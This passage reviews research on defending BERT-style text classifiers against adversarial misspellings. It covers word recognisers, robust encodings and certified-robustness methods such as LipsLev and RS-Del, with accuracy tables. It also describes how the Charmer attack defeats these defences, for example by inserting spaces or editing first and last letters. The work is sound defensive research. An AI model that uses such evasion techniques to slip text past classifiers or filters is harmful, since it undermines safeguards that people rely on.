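The word recogniser builds on a design that Sakaguchi and colleagues published in 2017, which describes each word by its first letter, its last letter, and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Problem" becomes p, then one each of b, e, l, o and r, then m. "Porblem" has the same description, so an attacker who can only swap inner letters can't change what the recogniser receives. A network then processes these descriptions in both directions along the sentence and predicts each correct word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

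To teach it about other edits, Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews with swaps, deletions, insertions and neighbouring-key errors. When it can't identify a word, it falls back on one of three options:

- **Pass-through:** leave the word as it is.
- **Neutral:** replace it with a word that carries no sentiment, such as "a".
- **Background:** ask a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of reviews with about 78,000 different words.

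The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on film reviews with each defence. The spell checker is After the Deadline, an open-source program that uses context.

| Defence | No edit | Worst swap | Worst single edit | Worst two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spell checker | 89.0 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 85.5 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
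| Recogniser, background | 89.3 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The neutral version did best against the worst single edit but lost two points on clean text. Swaps had no effect on it.

Yet the neutral version is not the most accurate recogniser. When Pruthi and colleagues misspelled every eligible word, it got 10.6 percent of words wrong, while the background version got only 6.9 percent wrong. They explain the difference by the number of options each version leaves to an attacker, which they call sensitivity:

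S = E_s [ number of different inputs the classifier receives / number of misspelled versions of s ]

Here E_s is again the average over sentences. In an invented example, an attacker tries 200 insertions in "beautiful", and the recogniser restores the word in 190 cases and fails to recognise the other 10. With the neutral fallback, the classifier receives two different sentences, one with "beautiful" and one with "a", so the sensitivity is 2/200, or 1 percent. With pass-through, it receives the sentence with "beautiful" and ten sentences with different misspellings, so the sensitivity is 11/200, or 5.5 percent.

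For models like BERT, the measured sensitivity was 30.3 percent with pass-through, 14.7 with the background recogniser and 11.3 with the neutral word. (The measure is less useful for comparing kinds of edit. The neutral version scores 17.5 percent for swaps, which can't affect it, and 0.8 percent for insertions. A word has only a handful of possible swaps, so even a single output is a large share of them.)

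Sensitivity also explains why the spell checker unexpectedly lowered the worst-case accuracy of a word-level classifier from 58.6 to 55.8 percent. Without the checker, nearly every misspelling becomes the same placeholder. The checker turns some misspellings into various wrong words, which gives the attacker more possible inputs to choose from.

The best fallback depends on the task. In paraphrase recognition, the neutral fallback does harm by altering names. Pass-through lost nothing on clean text and reached 84.5 percent under the worst single edit, compared with 82.5 percent for the neutral fallback.

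Correcting a text before translating it works similarly. Peters and Martins compared JamSpell, a fast spell checker that looks at three words at a time, with mT5, a language model they trained to correct whole sentences. When every word contained a swap, the text's chrF similarity to the original was 40.0. JamSpell raised it to 75.5 and mT5 to 85.8. Neither did much harm to clean text, lowering translation scores by less than half a COMET point with JamSpell and by at most 0.11 with mT5.

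As an earlier chapter described, correction hardly helped a system that was already robust and lowered scores on Reddit posts. Scores fell because correction worsened the translations of more posts than it improved. With the Tower model, correction by mT5 improved 29.2 percent of the translations and worsened 34.5 percent. JamSpell changed fewer translations but worsened more than twice as many as it improved.

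A corrector that could detect when to leave a post unchanged would therefore be useful. Always choosing the best of the three translations (uncorrected, JamSpell and mT5) would raise the small OPUS system's score from 77.5 to 78.7. Further training on Reddit posts raised it to 79.4 without a corrector.

Tao and colleagues likewise expect input correction to help most in search systems that compare texts by their embeddings. They expect it to help language models less, because character noise degrades their output less severely.

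### Giving similar spellings the same code

A recogniser has to guess the intended word, and an attacker can look for sentences where it guesses wrong. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids the guess by treating words that share a misspelling as the same word.

The misspelling "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. If "at" and "aunt" share a code, all three strings reach the classifier in the same form, whichever word the writer meant. Jones and colleagues use the most common word in each group as its code, so BERT would receive "at" in all three cases. A misspelling that could come from words in different groups gets the code of the most frequent of those words.

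The difficulty is deciding how many words to merge. One code for the whole vocabulary would make misspellings harmless and the classifier useless. A separate code for every word would lose no information but offer little protection. Jones and colleagues group the 100,000 most frequent words so as to maximize

γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Stability is higher when the misspellings of common words lead to few different codes, and fidelity is higher when common words don't share a code. With γ at 0, the program merges all words linked by a chain of shared misspellings, so "at" and "about" share a code even though they have no misspellings in common. Jones and colleagues chose a γ of 0.3, which gave the best results on film reviews.

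Their attacker can make up to one edit in each word but can't change the first or last letter. Even so, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. "The" has 78 possible spellings: the correct one, one deletion, 25 substitutions and 51 insertions. "Was" also has 78, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390, and the total is the product of these four numbers.

No one could run BERT on all 431,842,320 versions, but the codes make that unnecessary. Suppose all the spellings of "the" share one code, as do those of "movie" and those of "miserable", while the spellings of "was" lead to two codes because "ways" has its own. Then all the versions reduce to two coded sentences. If BERT labels both negative, that proves that no permitted misspelling can change the label. Such a proof for a given input is called certified robustness. Searching for a misspelling that changes the label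 and finding none is weaker evidence, since a better search might find one.

66 percent of film-review sentences had only one possible encoded form, so the attacker could not affect them. The table shows average accuracy across six tasks, in percent. Accuracy under attack is exact for the encodings, but for the first three systems it comes from a limited search, so their true worst-case accuracy could be lower.

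| System | Clean text | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on random misspellings | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| BERT with a word recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The encodings lowered accuracy on clean text by ten points, which is a large loss if attacks are rare. Accuracy fell more when the task depended on details. It fell from 84.6 to 69.1 percent for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only from 87.7 to 83.8 percent for recognizing paraphrases.

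The defence works even better if the attacker may only scramble inner letters. A search over such scrambles lowered ordinary BERT to 15.7 percent accuracy on average, while a version of the encodings built for scrambling guaranteed 81.4 percent. This fits Sperduti and Moreo's finding that few English words become identical when readers ignore the order of inner letters, so the encodings have to merge far fewer words.

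### When the attacker breaks the rules

The recogniser and the encodings both rely on the attacker following five rules, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues also imposed on Charmer in their restricted test on undefended BERT. They ran Charmer against both defences on film reviews, first with all five rules and then with one rule removed at a time. The table shows its success rates in percent.

| Rules | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
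|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Short words allowed | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Repeated changes to a word allowed | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Last letters allowed | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| First letters allowed | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| No rules | 100 | 100 |

With all the rules in force, the encodings stopped almost every attack. Allowing characters other than lower-case English letters alone raised Charmer's success rate from 0.96 to 98.09 percent. One reason is that these characters include the space. Both defences split text into words at spaces, so "mis erable" becomes two words, neither of which is a single edit away from "miserable".

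This is consistent with the guarantee from Jones and colleagues, which covered only edits within their rules. They could extend the encodings to cover edits to first and last letters, but many more words would then share misspellings and therefore codes, which would lower clean accuracy further. In this test, clean accuracy was 92.4 percent without a defence, 88.5 percent with the recogniser and 83.9 percent with the encodings.

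Most attacks still succeeded against the recogniser with the rules in place. Charmer could alter up to ten words, many more than the one or two edits in Pruthi and colleagues' own test. Without the rules, the recogniser seems to have made BERT easier to fool, as Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits with the recogniser and 1.47 without it. This may be because the recogniser replaces a word it can't identify with "a", whereas BERT on its own would still receive most of the word's letters.

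Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences give a false sense of robustness and that adversarial training is more promising. Their tests don't compare the two directly, because they allowed ten edits against the recogniser and only one against the adversarially trained model. But successful attacks on the recogniser averaged 1.28 edits, so at least 72 percent of them used just one. The adversarially trained model had about the same clean accuracy, and one edit fooled it on only 20 percent of reviews, so the conclusion seems justified for attackers who follow no rules.

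For ordinary typos, which nobody chooses for their effect on a classifier, the rules matter less than this comparison suggests.

### Proofs that cover more edits

A proof of robustness to every edit within a given distance would close these loopholes, because it would hold whichever letters the attacker changed. Without shared codes, there are too many edited versions of a text to check one by one, so researchers calculate limits on how much the model's output can change.

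One way to prove that a model is robust on a given text is to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that any permitted misspelling could give each number inside the model. Suppose the final score for "negative" must lie between 1.2 and 2.0 and the score for "positive" between 0.3 and 0.9. The lowest possible "negative" score is higher than the highest possible "positive" score, so no permitted misspelling can change the label from negative.

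Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used this method in 2019 against up to three character substitutions, but not insertions or deletions. Jones and colleagues report that it guarantees 74.9 percent accuracy on film reviews, compared with 80.7 percent for their own encodings. The ranges widen with each layer and soon become too wide to prove anything, so the method suits small networks. It doesn't work with BERT, partly because a misspelling can change the number of tokens.

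*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers insertions and deletions as well. Its method, LipsLev, limits how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores. If the correct label leads by 2.5 and no edit can reduce the lead by more than 1, two edits cannot change the label. The limit holds for any text, so checking a new text takes a single run of the classifier.

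The paper compares LipsLev with RS-Del, a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. RS-Del classifies many copies of a text, each with random parts deleted, and takes a majority vote. An edited character is missing from many of the copies, which limits its influence on the vote. The table gives results for news items in one of the paper's settings. Certified accuracy is the share of items that the method labels correctly and for which it proves that the label can't change.

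| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 |
| RS-Del | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% | 1.68 |

LipsLev did much better than RS-Del on these items. In one setting on another dataset, RS-Del certified 22 percent of texts against one edit, compared with 15 percent for LipsLev. Neither method can guarantee much beyond one edit, and swapping two adjacent characters counts as two. Certified accuracy may also understate how robust a classifier is, because there may be no damaging edit even when the method fails to prove it.

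Higher certified accuracy is also not always desirable, because a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a classifier correctly labels "the jokes are now funny" as positive and that label is certified for one edit, the classifier must also label "the jokes are not funny" as positive, which is wrong.
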